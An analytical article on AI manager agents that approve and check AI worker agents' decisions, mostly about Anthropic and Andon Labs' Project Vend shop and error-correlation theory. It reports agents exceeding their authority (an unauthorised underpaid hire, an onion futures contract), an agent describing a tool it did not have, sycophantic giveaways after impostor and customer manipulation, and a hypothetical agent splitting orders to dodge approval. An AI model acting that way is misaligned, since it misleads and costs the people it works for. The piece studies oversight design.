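# Failures of AI managers that supervise AI workers in business operations

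## What an AI manager is supposed to do

Companies and researchers have begun to run small businesses with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. In some of these businesses, one model supervises others. The supervising model, called a manager agent, sets goals for the other models, reviews their work or approves their decisions. The models it supervises, called worker agents, deal with customers, buy stock, set prices and report back. As in an ordinary firm, much of the manager's purpose is to catch workers' mistakes before they cost money.

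A customer might ask an AI shopkeeper for a discount that it can't grant without its AI manager's approval. The shopkeeper asks the manager and mentions that the customer is in a difficult situation. The manager has instructions to protect the shop's margins and is strict at first, but after some back and forth it agrees to make an exception. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run real shops, described exchanges of this kind in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview.

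The shopkeeper and the manager are both agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The shopkeeper reads the customer's message, looks up what the item cost, reads the result, writes to the manager, reads the answer and replies to the customer. Each of those steps needs a tool that somebody built.

The tools are part of the scaffolding, which also includes the model's starting instructions, its stored notes and the rules it must follow. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. In either sense, an agent can fail because of its scaffolding. Andon Labs'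 *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a shop agent that worked through Slack, a workplace messaging program. The agent saw only the names of the people who wrote to it, so it had almost no way to tell a real employee from an impostor. Some users made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and talked the agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 each.

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. A shop's full history does not fit, so shopkeeper agents keep notes. Andon Labs traces some of its agents' false statements about orders to facts that had dropped out of the window. The window also limits what a manager can judge. In the discount case, it contains the manager's instructions and the shopkeeper's account of the customer. It includes the customer's own messages and the item's cost only if the scaffolding adds them or the manager looks them up. The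 manager learns everything else from what the shopkeeper writes in the agent-to-agent channel, where the two agents exchange messages.

### Why the shopkeeper got a manager

The shop in Backlund's story belonged to Project Vend, an experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase, in which a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month without a manager. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, order stock, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It found suppliers for unusual requests and turned down orders for sensitive items. But customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave things away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without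 research and sold some below cost. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and the steepest fall in its net value came from a large purchase of metal cubes.

These customers were not typical. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, a blog post of the same month and title, immediately questioned whether anyone could trust Anthropic's staff not to trick the agent. They did trick it, eagerly, so the losses are weak evidence of how it would do with shoppers who weren't trying to, but they do show a consistent weakness. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to say yes. It proposed stronger instructions, better search, a system for customer records and perhaps special training,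 but not a second agent.

In the second phase, Claudius reported to a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space that the team added this agent because Claudius was not putting the finances first. The team had it keep track of the finances and instructed it to always prioritise profit.

There was some reason to think an AI manager could help keep other agents on track. One of Andon Labs' agents launched a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. After someone asked whether the scheme was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that agents generally stayed on track better when its employees or well-meaning customers reminded them of the profit goal. A manager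 agent might give such reminders all day without human involvement.

Unlike the people who gave those reminders, a manager agent may well have the same training as the agent it supervises. In its account of the first phase, Anthropic had already raised the possibility that several agents built on similar models would go wrong for similar reasons. Mistakes that two agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they largely determine how many errors a second approver catches.

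### Four jobs

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manager agent that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to people or agents, monitors progress, revises the plan and keeps the human in charge informed. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a software framework for agents that run on small models, gives a similar list that ends with quality assurance and validation. For a business that wants fewer errors, it is more useful to separate the manager's work into four jobs: setting targets, dividing work, approving decisions and checking results.

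A manager can correct a worker's priorities by setting targets. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December account of the second phase, gives two example targets for the shopkeeper, which are to sell 100 items this week and to make no sale at a loss. A target like the second directly addresses the problem of an agent that pleases each customer and ignores what the stock cost. It cannot stop a particular bad sale, though, because the manager learns of the sale afterwards, if at all. A poor target can also cause errors, since an agent that must sell 100 items can do so by pricing them too low.

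An AI manager is supposed to divide work so that its workers don't duplicate tasks or leave gaps. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent assigns parts of a question to subagents. In early versions, its instructions could be as short as an order to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In a shop, two agents could similarly order the same crate of drinks while a refund request goes unanswered. Clear assignments help prevent this, but they don't stop a worker with the right task from making the wrong decision.

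More active management does not always produce better results. Masters and colleagues had GPT-5 manage 20 simulated workflows, with five runs of each. A manager that assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone reached an average goal completion of 0.502. A manager that reasoned about its next move at every step reached 0.313, and one that chose its type of action at random reached 0.135. The step-by-step manager did keep more of the constraints on the work than the one that assigned everything at the start (0.589 against 0.475), and its lead was wider in workflows heavy with documents and audits. Every version had a manager, so the experiment cannot show how the workers would have done without one. The results do suggest that a manager can help workers keep to constraints and also hinder them from finishing the job, which is a reason to score the two separately.

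One job of an AI manager is to approve decisions. This depends on an approval gate, a rule that a decision takes effect only after the manager approves it. Seymour Cash's instructions to Claudius included such a rule for all financial decisions. Before any money moves, a gate can stop a sale below cost, an unlawful contract or a refund for an order that never existed. In the case of the $5 MacBooks, Andon Labs required human approval for the final purchase, and no order went out. But a gate covers only the types of decision it names, so if it applies only to discounts, the worker can still issue store credit without approval.

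A manager checks results after the worker has acted. In an example from Anthropic, a travel agent program ends a conversation with a message that the flight has been booked, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A manager that checks the database can catch false reports and unfinished work, often in time to repair the damage. It may miss both if it reads only the worker's messages. When Andon Labs asked one of its agents, which ran on GPT-5, how it used Amazon, the agent gave the name and inputs of a tool for filling shopping carts that it did not have, and it added more detail when questioned further. In the formal model that Masters and colleagues propose, the manager sees the plan and the chat history but may have to use an action to inspect the finished documents or the workers' detailed logs. Real businesses also have to decide whether to inspect work,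 since inspection takes time and computing.

### Names for the errors

A false approval lets through a decision that the manager should have refused. In Project Vend's second phase both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a US law of 1958 forbids. A false refusal blocks a decision that the manager should have allowed. Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online; a manager that vetoed this sale would have made a false refusal. (Claudius managed to lose the sale unaided, by promising to keep the request in mind.)

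Both terms assume a standard for what the right decision was. Sometimes the right decision is easy to identify, as with a price below cost or a contract that breaks the law. A modest discount for a regular customer who has had a bad week is harder to judge, because it may bring the customer back, and two sensible human managers could disagree. Counts of false approvals are most convincing when the standard was set before anyone looked at the AI manager's answers.

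An AI manager is rubber-stamping when it approves a request without making any check that could have led to a refusal. For instance, it might approve every refund request without opening the order. The term describes how the manager reached its decision, which may still be right. If nine in ten refund requests are genuine, a manager that approves them all is right nine times in ten.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and please whoever it is talking to. Andon Labs called all its agents very sycophantic, and one of them sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and congratulated them. A manager agent spends much of its time talking to its worker, so it may give in to the worker's argument as readily as the worker gave in to the customer's.

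Conversational drift is a slower failure, in which agents move away from their task and from checkable facts over a long exchange. Anthropic's staff, for example, found that the shopkeeper and manager had chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Petersson told Latent Space his hypothesis that the agents' own messages gradually fill the context window and crowd out outside information. If he is right, drift would make a manager worse at every job that depends on prices, orders and stock.

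### What an approval rate can and cannot tell

A count of approvals isn't enough to show that an AI manager is rubber-stamping requests. According to Anthropic, Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. That ratio looks lax, but it could be appropriate if most of the requests were reasonable.

Suppose a manager receives 900 requests, approves 800 and refuses 100. If exactly 100 were bad and those are the ones it refused, its record is perfect. Now suppose that 450 were bad and that the manager refused one request in nine at random. On average it would turn down 50 bad requests and 50 good ones, which leaves 400 false approvals and 50 false refusals. The approval rate is 89% in both cases. In general, if a share *b* of requests is bad, the manager approves a share *f* of the bad ones and refuses a share *r* of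 the good ones, then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) + *bf*.

One observed number cannot fix three unknowns. Somebody has to go through the requests and judge them, including the ones that the manager approved.

A high approval rate can also be a sign that the manager's checks work. A shopkeeper that has learnt that its manager refuses every price under a certain margin may stop submitting such prices, so nearly every request the manager receives is acceptable. Refusals do not show that a manager checks requests either, since the random manager in the example refused 100 without checking any.

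Testing the manager's checks directly gives better evidence. An experimenter can include requests that any competent manager would refuse, or send the same request twice but change one decisive fact, such as raising the cost above the proposed price. If the answer stays the same, the manager has probably ignored that fact. The experimenter can also use logs to see whether the manager looked anything up before it answered.

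### The question to ask of the evidence

An AI manager is supposed to reduce the number of bad decisions that take effect, compared with the same workers without a manager. The workers have to be the same because a business that adds a manager often changes the model, the tools and the instructions in the same month, and any of these could explain an improvement. Only decisions that take effect count, because a refusal saves nothing if the customer gets the money another way. The count also has to include bad decisions that start with the manager, such as a reckless target or a contract it invented, because these would not have happened without it. False refusals should be counted as well as false approvals, because a manager that refuses everything would block every bad discount but leave the business with very few sales.

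## Theory: when a second approver helps and when it does not

Economists have long studied the trade-off between false approvals and false refusals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, discussion paper 1985, journal article 1986) compares two ways of choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau reviews every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, so a project needs approval from both. In a polyarchy, two firms review projects separately, and either can go ahead without the other. A worker agent and its approval gate form a hierarchy in this sense.

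Every decision maker in the model makes mistakes. If each accepts a given project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*², and a polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Since *p*² is smaller than *p*, requiring a second approval lowers the chance of acceptance for every project, good or bad, which reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. The higher bureau never sees the projects that the lower bureau rejects, so it can't approve the good ones among them.

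Whether this is a good trade depends on the projects that one decision maker accepts and the other rejects. A hierarchy turns all of these down and a polyarchy takes them all, so the hierarchy earns more when they lose money on average. That is more likely when bad projects are common or expensive. The same test applies when a shop adds a manager agent to a lone worker, since the manager can block only requests that the worker has passed.

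Sah and Stiglitz's basic model assumes that both decision makers are equally good, that each looks at a project once, and that one project's profit doesn't depend on another's. Most importantly, it assumes that their judgements are independent, so the manager is no more likely to pass a bad request because the worker passed it.

Sah and Stiglitz's companion paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), argues that if decision makers err independently, enough of them in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, even if each did only slightly better than chance. Only the cost would prevent it. Li and Hai (2026) dropped the assumption of independence in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They found that if agents' errors are correlated, some error remains however many of them vote, and as the correlation approaches its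 maximum, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single agent.

### When both agents make the same mistakes

The correlation between two agents' decisions, *r*, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always decide alike. It has to be measured among bad requests alone or among good requests alone. Otherwise two excellent agents would look highly correlated simply because both pass the good requests and refuse the bad ones. Li and Hai give *r* as the amount by which the chance of a joint approval exceeds *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranged, this gives the chance that two agents with the same pass rate both approve a request:

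P(both pass) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the manager passes a bad request that the worker has already passed, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). If the manager passes half of all bad requests and *r* = 0.8, it passes 90% of those that reach it, because the worker has already caught most of the ones the manager would have caught.

In an invented example, customers make 100 requests, of which 80 are bad. Each agent passes half the bad requests and 90% of the good ones, and *r* is the same for both kinds. The fractions are averages over many such batches.

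| | Bad requests approved (of 80) | Good requests approved (of 20) | Good requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 40 | 18 | 2 |
| With an independent manager (*r* = 0) | 20 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| With a correlated manager (*r* = 0.8) | 36 | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| With a perfect copy (*r* = 1) | 40 | 18 | 2 |

The independent manager stops 20 bad requests and loses 1.8 good ones. Ignoring the cost of running it, it pays for itself as long as a lost good sale costs less than about 11 times as much as a bad approval. The correlated manager stops only 4 bad requests and loses about 0.4 good ones. The ratio is the same, so the same share of its refusals are correct, but it refuses far fewer requests.

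Li and Hai's model allows the correlation to differ between good and bad requests. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 for the bad requests in the example and 0 for the good ones. The manager then passes 90% of both the bad and the good requests it receives. Its review is no more informative than refusing one request in ten at random, even though the manager would do much better than chance if it judged all 100 requests by itself.

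Agents' errors can coincide even when the agents don't copy each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied this problem in software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version can make up for another's faults. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. If every version is more likely to fail on the hard inputs, the versions will tend to fail together, even if the teams never communicate.

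The same thing can happen with requests to a shop. Suppose half the bad requests are obvious and each agent passes 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each agent passes 90%. Within each group, the agents decide independently. Each agent still passes half the bad requests overall, but both pass 41% of them (*r* = 0.64), compared with 25% if their decisions were fully independent. About 33 of the 80 bad requests therefore get through instead of 20. A manager that does well on obvious cases may add little, because the worker was already refusing most of those.

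Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the research on separately written versions of the same software and concluded that the versions don't fail independently. They still found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one. Researchers disagreed about the size of the gain, which is hard to establish without measuring how often the versions fail together.

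There are further reasons to expect a high correlation when the manager and the worker are both language models, even different ones. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that different models often have similar designs and overlapping training data. Li and Hai found substantial correlation between models from different families. A different model can still help as a second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairing a fresh-context review with a review by a different model caught more planted errors than two fresh-context reviews.

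A business can also choose a better manager instead of a more independent one. Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation* gives a formula for loans that default together, which also works for agents with unequal error rates. It replaces *p*² with *p*₁*p*₂ and *p*(1 − *p*) with the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). If the worker passes half of the 80 bad requests and the manager passes only 10%, 4 get through when their errors are independent. Even if the worker makes every error the manager makes, only 8 get through, since both agents have to approve. So a capable manager can help a lot despite correlated errors, provided it doesn't reach 10% by refusing nearly all requests.

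### How a manager can make things worse

An approval gate can only block requests that the worker has already approved. Adding a manager, however poor its judgement, therefore cannot increase the number of bad requests approved unless the worker starts deciding differently.

Sah and Stiglitz also model decision makers who each estimate a project's profit and accept the project if the estimate clears a bar. They show that the best bar is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. This is because the lower bureau knows that someone will recheck its decisions, and the higher bureau knows that every project it receives has already passed one check. With both bars lowered, a hierarchy may not reject more bad projects than a polyarchy does.

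In their model this is good management, because the bureaus set their approval standards to maximise the organisation's profit. It is also sensible for a worker to forward doubtful cases to a reliable manager. The danger is that the worker relies on a check that is weaker than expected.

In a variation of the invented example, the worker passes 80% of the bad requests, or 64 of 80, to the manager because it expects the manager to catch the mistakes. The manager would pass half of them if it judged the facts alone, but the worker argues the customer's case well and persuades it to pass 70%. About 45 bad requests now take effect, compared with 40 when the worker had no manager. The worker may also forward more good requests, but it was already passing 18 of the 20, so the shop can gain at most 2 good sales, compared with 5 more bad ones.

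Neither failing would have done this damage alone. If only the worker had relaxed, 32 bad requests would have got through, and if only the manager had been persuaded, 28 would have, both fewer than 40. An experiment that tests a manager on a fixed set of requests holds the worker's behaviour constant, so it can show that the manager helps even when a business that installs the same manager gets worse results.

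Hospitals have long used a similar rule, under which two nurses must check a medication before giving it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checks and 2.98 with one. The older study expressed doubt that such a small difference mattered clinically. One objection to double-checking is that it spreads responsibility, much as the relaxed worker leaves the hard part to its manager.

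The second nurse may also start from the first nurse's answer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites an observational study in which nurses carried out the double-check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for each medication, and the researchers called the checks "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had not changed for three shifts.

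Like the second nurse, a manager agent usually starts with someone else's answer in front of it, though the comparison is limited because language models don't get tired at the end of a shift. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that when people decide in sequence, early opinions can have an outsized influence on later ones. In their method, a person and a machine decide separately before anyone compares the answers. A shop could do something similar by giving its manager agent the order and the price list and asking for a decision before showing it the worker's recommendation. If the manager refuses more bad requests this way, seeing the recommendation first was causing some of its false approvals.

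### Facts the manager never gets and losses that move

In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, the lower bureau tells the higher one only whether it thinks a project is good, but the higher bureau also observes the project itself. Many manager agents can't make their own observation. If a shopkeeper agent writes that an item cost $10 when it cost $15, even a manager with excellent judgement will approve a sale at $12, which loses $3.

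This limits what better judgement can achieve. Suppose the worker in the example passes its usual 40 bad requests, and in 30 of them its report omits or misstates the fact that makes the request bad. A manager that reasoned perfectly could then stop only 10. Building the manager on a completely different model would reduce the correlation that comes from shared training, but the other 30 would still get through because both agents would be using the same faulty information.

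Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer where a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent buys materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks. Each does its job correctly based on the number it received. Reid and colleagues argue that a human colleague might have questioned the figure, whereas an agent typically accepts it. But to check the figure, an agent would need information besides the forecast, such as last year's sales.

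The hospital guidance addresses this by having the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. A manager agent can do the equivalent with a tool that reads the supplier's invoice or the customer's order directly. The tool adds time and expense to every request, but nothing else can catch the 30 misreported cases in the example.

Approvers miss other losses because the decisions that cause them never come up for approval. In another of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical cases, one agent tries to keep products in stock while a second tries to keep cash free. The second agent introduces a rule that the chief financial officer must approve any order above $10,000. The first starts splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The rule is followed for every order it covers, but the smaller purchases avoid review and the company loses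 its bulk discounts.

The same thing can happen without scheming. An AI shopkeeper that tries to please a disappointed customer but cannot offer a discount may offer something else, as when refunds replaced discounts in Project Vend's second phase. Suppose a manager refuses 20 discounts of $5 on items that sell for $20, and all the customers buy anyway. The shop has saved $100. If the worker later gives five of those customers a full refund and lets them keep the goods, the shop loses the $100 it saved. Someone who judged the manager by the number of discounts it refused would still see 20 good decisions.

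### Conversations, learning and targets

The arithmetic so far treats each request as if it were decided only once. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, a rejected project is never reconsidered. But a worker agent can make the same request again, as the shopkeeper did in Backlund's discount case.

Repeated requests quickly reduce the benefit of a gate. Suppose the independent manager in the example has a 50% chance of refusing a bad request each time, regardless of its earlier decisions. If the worker asks up to three times, 87.5% of the bad requests it submits will eventually be approved, and the number that take effect will rise from 20 to 35. The number would be higher still if the worker also persuaded the manager. It would stay at 20 if the manager recorded its refusals and stuck to them. The formula also leaves out drift, since it uses the same pass rate for the manager after a thousand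 messages as at the start.

The pass rates also stay fixed over time, because neither agent learns. A real worker might notice which arguments succeed and use them more often, or discover the manager's limit and stop making requests beyond it. The manager could also learn from its mistakes if someone showed it which approvals had lost money. These changes would have opposing effects, and the theory cannot predict which will be stronger.

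Finally, Sah and Stiglitz leave incentives aside and assume that both kinds of organisation choose from the same set of projects, though they acknowledge that different organisations would encourage people to propose different projects. An AI manager that sets targets directly influences what its worker proposes. If a poor target doubled the bad requests in the example from 80 to 160, even an independent manager would let 40 through, as many as the worker approved when it had no manager.

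## Project Vend's second phase: a shopkeeper and its chief executive

In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a manager agent supervise a shopkeeper agent that had real stock and customers. The shop, which had lost money in the first phase, began to make money, but Anthropic concluded that the manager had not helped much and might even have hindered the business. The published figures give some support to that conclusion, but they are not conclusive because so much else changed in the same months.

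### Three agents and one approval rule

Claudius was still the shopkeeper but now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7. Seymour Cash, its chief executive, ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered the T-shirts, hats, socks and other branded goods that staff asked for, using its own tools for putting images on objects. Anthropic did not train a model specially to run a shop or add new defences against customers who tried to trick the agents.

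Cash had a tool for giving Claudius "objectives and key results", a management term for goals with numbers attached. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a diagram of the set-up in which Cash also communicates with Clothius and human staff through Slack. Cash therefore could learn about the shop from sources other than Claudius, and in at least one case it wrote to a customer itself.

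In one message, Cash praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target. Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, of which the shop had so far earned $2,649.20. It also required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited prices that gave a margin below 50%. The margin rule protected the shop's profit, which the revenue target did not. Cash also miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when its own figures leave $12,350.80. The error did no harm, but checking figures is a large part of a manager's job.

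The approval rule was broad, but Anthropic describes no software that would have stopped Claudius from offering a discount without asking. Purchases were more tightly controlled because Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check each purchase before the shop paid for it.

People stopped other mistakes too. Andon Labs describes a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent, which traded under the same name as Claudius's shop, drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. The email failed a human review and was never sent. Because people intervened like this, a shop's profit is a poor measure of how many errors its AI manager caught.

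### What Cash approved and refused

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Cash refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%.

The fall in discounts is the best evidence that Cash helped as manager, but its refusals can't easily explain the fall. If Claudius had asked for discounts as often as it once granted them, and Cash had refused one request in nine, its average rate for lenient requests of all kinds, discounts would have fallen by only 11%.

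For refusals alone to produce an 80% fall, Cash would have had to refuse four in five discount requests. If it made 100 refusals, all for discounts, then 25 of its 800 approvals would have been for discounts and the other 775 for refunds, credits, gifts and similar favours. Cash would then have been strict only about discounts.

The other possibility is that Claudius asked for far fewer discounts. Cash may have contributed to that, since its margin rule or the prospect of a refusal could have discouraged Claudius from asking. But Anthropic says that better prompts helped with Claudius's unwise discounts, and that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Either change could have reduced requests even without a manager.

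Some refusals may also have been reversed later, as in the discount case Backlund described to Latent Space. A count of requests would include both the refusal and the later approval, even though the refusal saved no money.

### Why refunds and store credits matter

A few full refunds can cancel out what a manager saves by refusing discounts, as in the earlier example with 20 refusals. Store credit can have the same effect later, since it costs the shop nothing until the customer spends it.

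Whether this happened depends on how much each type of concession cost before Cash arrived. Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be the monthly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits at that time. If the average size of each stayed the same, the fall in discounts and giveaways saved 0.8*D* + 0.5*G*. Tripling the refunds and doubling the credits cost an extra 2*R* + *C*. The shop came out ahead only if

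0.8*D* + 0.5*G* > 2*R* + *C*.

Suppose a shop used to grant 100 discounts of $5 and give away 10 items worth $20 each month. Cutting the discounts by 80% and the giveaways by 50% would save $500 a month. If the shop also used to issue 10 refunds and 5 store credits of $20 each per month, the increase in refunds and credits would cost $500, which cancels the saving. The shop would have gained overall if it had started with fewer refunds, and lost if it had started with more. Anthropic published the percentage changes without the starting amounts, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real shop.

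Anthropic presents the refunds and credits as replacements for discounts and says that both gave up the revenue entirely. That may be too harsh on Cash. A customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, and a manager that denied it would be making a false refusal. The shop had also started using payment links, which let it collect money before ordering an item. If a prepaid order fails, the shop has to issue a refund, which it wouldn't need to do if the customer hadn't yet paid. The shop was also expanding to new locations, so refunds could have tripled partly because sales had grown. Refunds as a share of orders, with the reason for each, would be much more informative.

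### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem with this, and Cash replied enthusiastically and designed the deal itself.

Cash had looked up two wholesale suppliers. One charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound for onions, and the other gave prices only on request. Cash set a fixed price of $0.65 a pound, the middle of the first supplier's range, which came to $260 for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than the fixed price, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Cash's next step was to get exact quotes from both suppliers. It thought the idea could work for other goods too.

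Under these terms, the shop would never have handled any onions. Unless it fixed its own price with a supplier, it was betting that onions would not become more expensive. At $0.80 a pound it would have owed the engineer $60, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. If the price had doubled to $1.30, the shop would have lost $260. Its potential loss had no upper limit, but it could gain at most $260, and only if onions became free. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, so the contract had no built-in profit margin, although Cash had demanded a 50% margin from Claudius.

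Another staff member then told the agents that the contract would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

It is doubtful that the Act covered this contract. Anthropic says the Act bans such contracts, but its text in the U.S. Code, *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024), is narrower. It prohibits contracts for the future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which broadly means an organised exchange. A private deal between an office shop and one customer does not obviously fit that description, though other rules on financial contracts might apply. Breaking the Act is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000.

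The contract was a bad decision whether or not it was legal. Few human shop managers would know about the onion law, but most would wonder why a snack shop should insure somebody against a rise in onion prices. Cash had no reason to approve the deal, but it approved it and wrote the terms. The added layer of management made this case worse if Claudius would have turned the engineer away without a manager. But Claudius had seen no problem with the idea, so it might have drafted a similar contract by itself.

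Cash wrote to the engineer directly and had the suppliers' prices, so a misleading report from Claudius doesn't explain the failure either. The two agents probably had the same weakness. Anthropic suggests more generally that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Giving a model the title and instructions of a chief executive did not make it examine this deal any more critically, though one episode can't show how often the two agents made the same errors.

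Cash may not have checked the objection any better than it had checked the proposal. Anthropic's account doesn't mention either agent looking up the Act between the staff member's warning and the cancellation. Giving way quickly protected the shop this time because the person who objected was trying to help it, but it would have been a weakness with someone who wasn't, as when staff talked Claudius into announcing that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

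### A security guard at $10 an hour

A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to find out who they were. It then asked the person who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius mentioned its manager only after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire people, saying that the hire "would need CEO approval anyway".

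Setting a wage is a financial decision, so Cash's rule covered it. But the rule could work only if Claudius noticed mid-conversation that it was approaching a decision that needed approval. Claudius was still negotiating the wage and may have intended to ask Cash before agreeing to it. Even so, the staff member could have started work on the basis of the offer and expected the shop to pay.

Claudius's remark also did nothing to correct the plan. The person who objected had given it two good reasons to stop, that it could not employ people and that the wage was too low. Claudius answered that somebody else would have had to approve the hire. This resembles the behavior of the worker in the theoretical example, which submits doubtful requests because it expects its manager to catch the bad ones. Cash had not yet seen the request, and its record with lenient requests and onions gave no assurance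 that it would have refused. However, a single remark made after an objection is weak evidence that Claudius habitually relied on its manager in this way.

Anthropic could have made the rule harder to overlook by building it into the tools. If Claudius could offer paid work only through a form that went to Cash, it could not hire anyone without asking. It could still make promises in ordinary messages, so a business would also need to tell its staff that the shopkeeper's promises don't count until they have seen the approval.

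### Did the shop profit in spite of its manager?

Anthropic says the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive, Cash, rather than because of it. That would mean profits would have been higher without Cash. The refunds, the store credits, the onion contract and the nights the two agents spent exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all make this plausible. The points against it are the fall in discounts and giveaways, the 100 or so refusals, and any effect Cash's targets had on Claudius.

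The timing offers little evidence that Cash improved the shop's results. The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent profits from October. Cash was already setting targets for the third quarter, which normally runs from July to September. At the end of August, Andon Labs reported that a chief executive agent and two operations agents had been working together for months in one of its shops. It did not name the shop, but the structure matches Project Vend's. None of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though its staff regularly intervened.

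So Cash had probably been in charge for some time before the profits became steady. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the new model is an obvious alternative explanation for October's improvement. Cash may still have helped despite the delay, because Anthropic tightened its instructions at some point and it might have become useful only after that.

Many other changes could have raised profits without a manager:

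| Change during the second phase | How it could have raised profits |
|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | Better judgement about prices and customers |
| Inventory system that always shows what the shop paid | Fewer accidental sales below cost |
| Web browser and deeper supplier research | Better suppliers and more accurate quotes |
| Customer records | Fewer lost or confused orders |
| Payment links | Money in hand before the shop orders an item |
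| Clothius and a laser etching machine | Profitable merchandise, including some tungsten cubes |
| More machines in San Francisco, New York and London | More sales, since the profit chart combines all locations |
| Customers who had tired of haggling | Less pressure for discounts |

Backlund also told Latent Space that the team split Claudius into parallel branches so it could handle several customers' requests at once. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not completely separate and that it kept changing the architecture throughout. Cash's arrival was therefore only one of many differences between the earlier shop and the later one.

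Anthropic did not run the improved shop without a manager. With machines in three cities, it could have run a rough test by switching Cash on and off in alternate weeks at each machine while keeping the model, tools and prompts the same. Comparing each machine with itself would have controlled for any differences between customers in London and San Francisco. The test would have needed many weeks, because weekly sales at a small shop vary a lot, and it would have had to count the cost of refunds and credits as well as discounts.

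The *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom later tested the set-ups from both phases, but its reporters were trying to break them, and the set-ups differed in much more than the manager.

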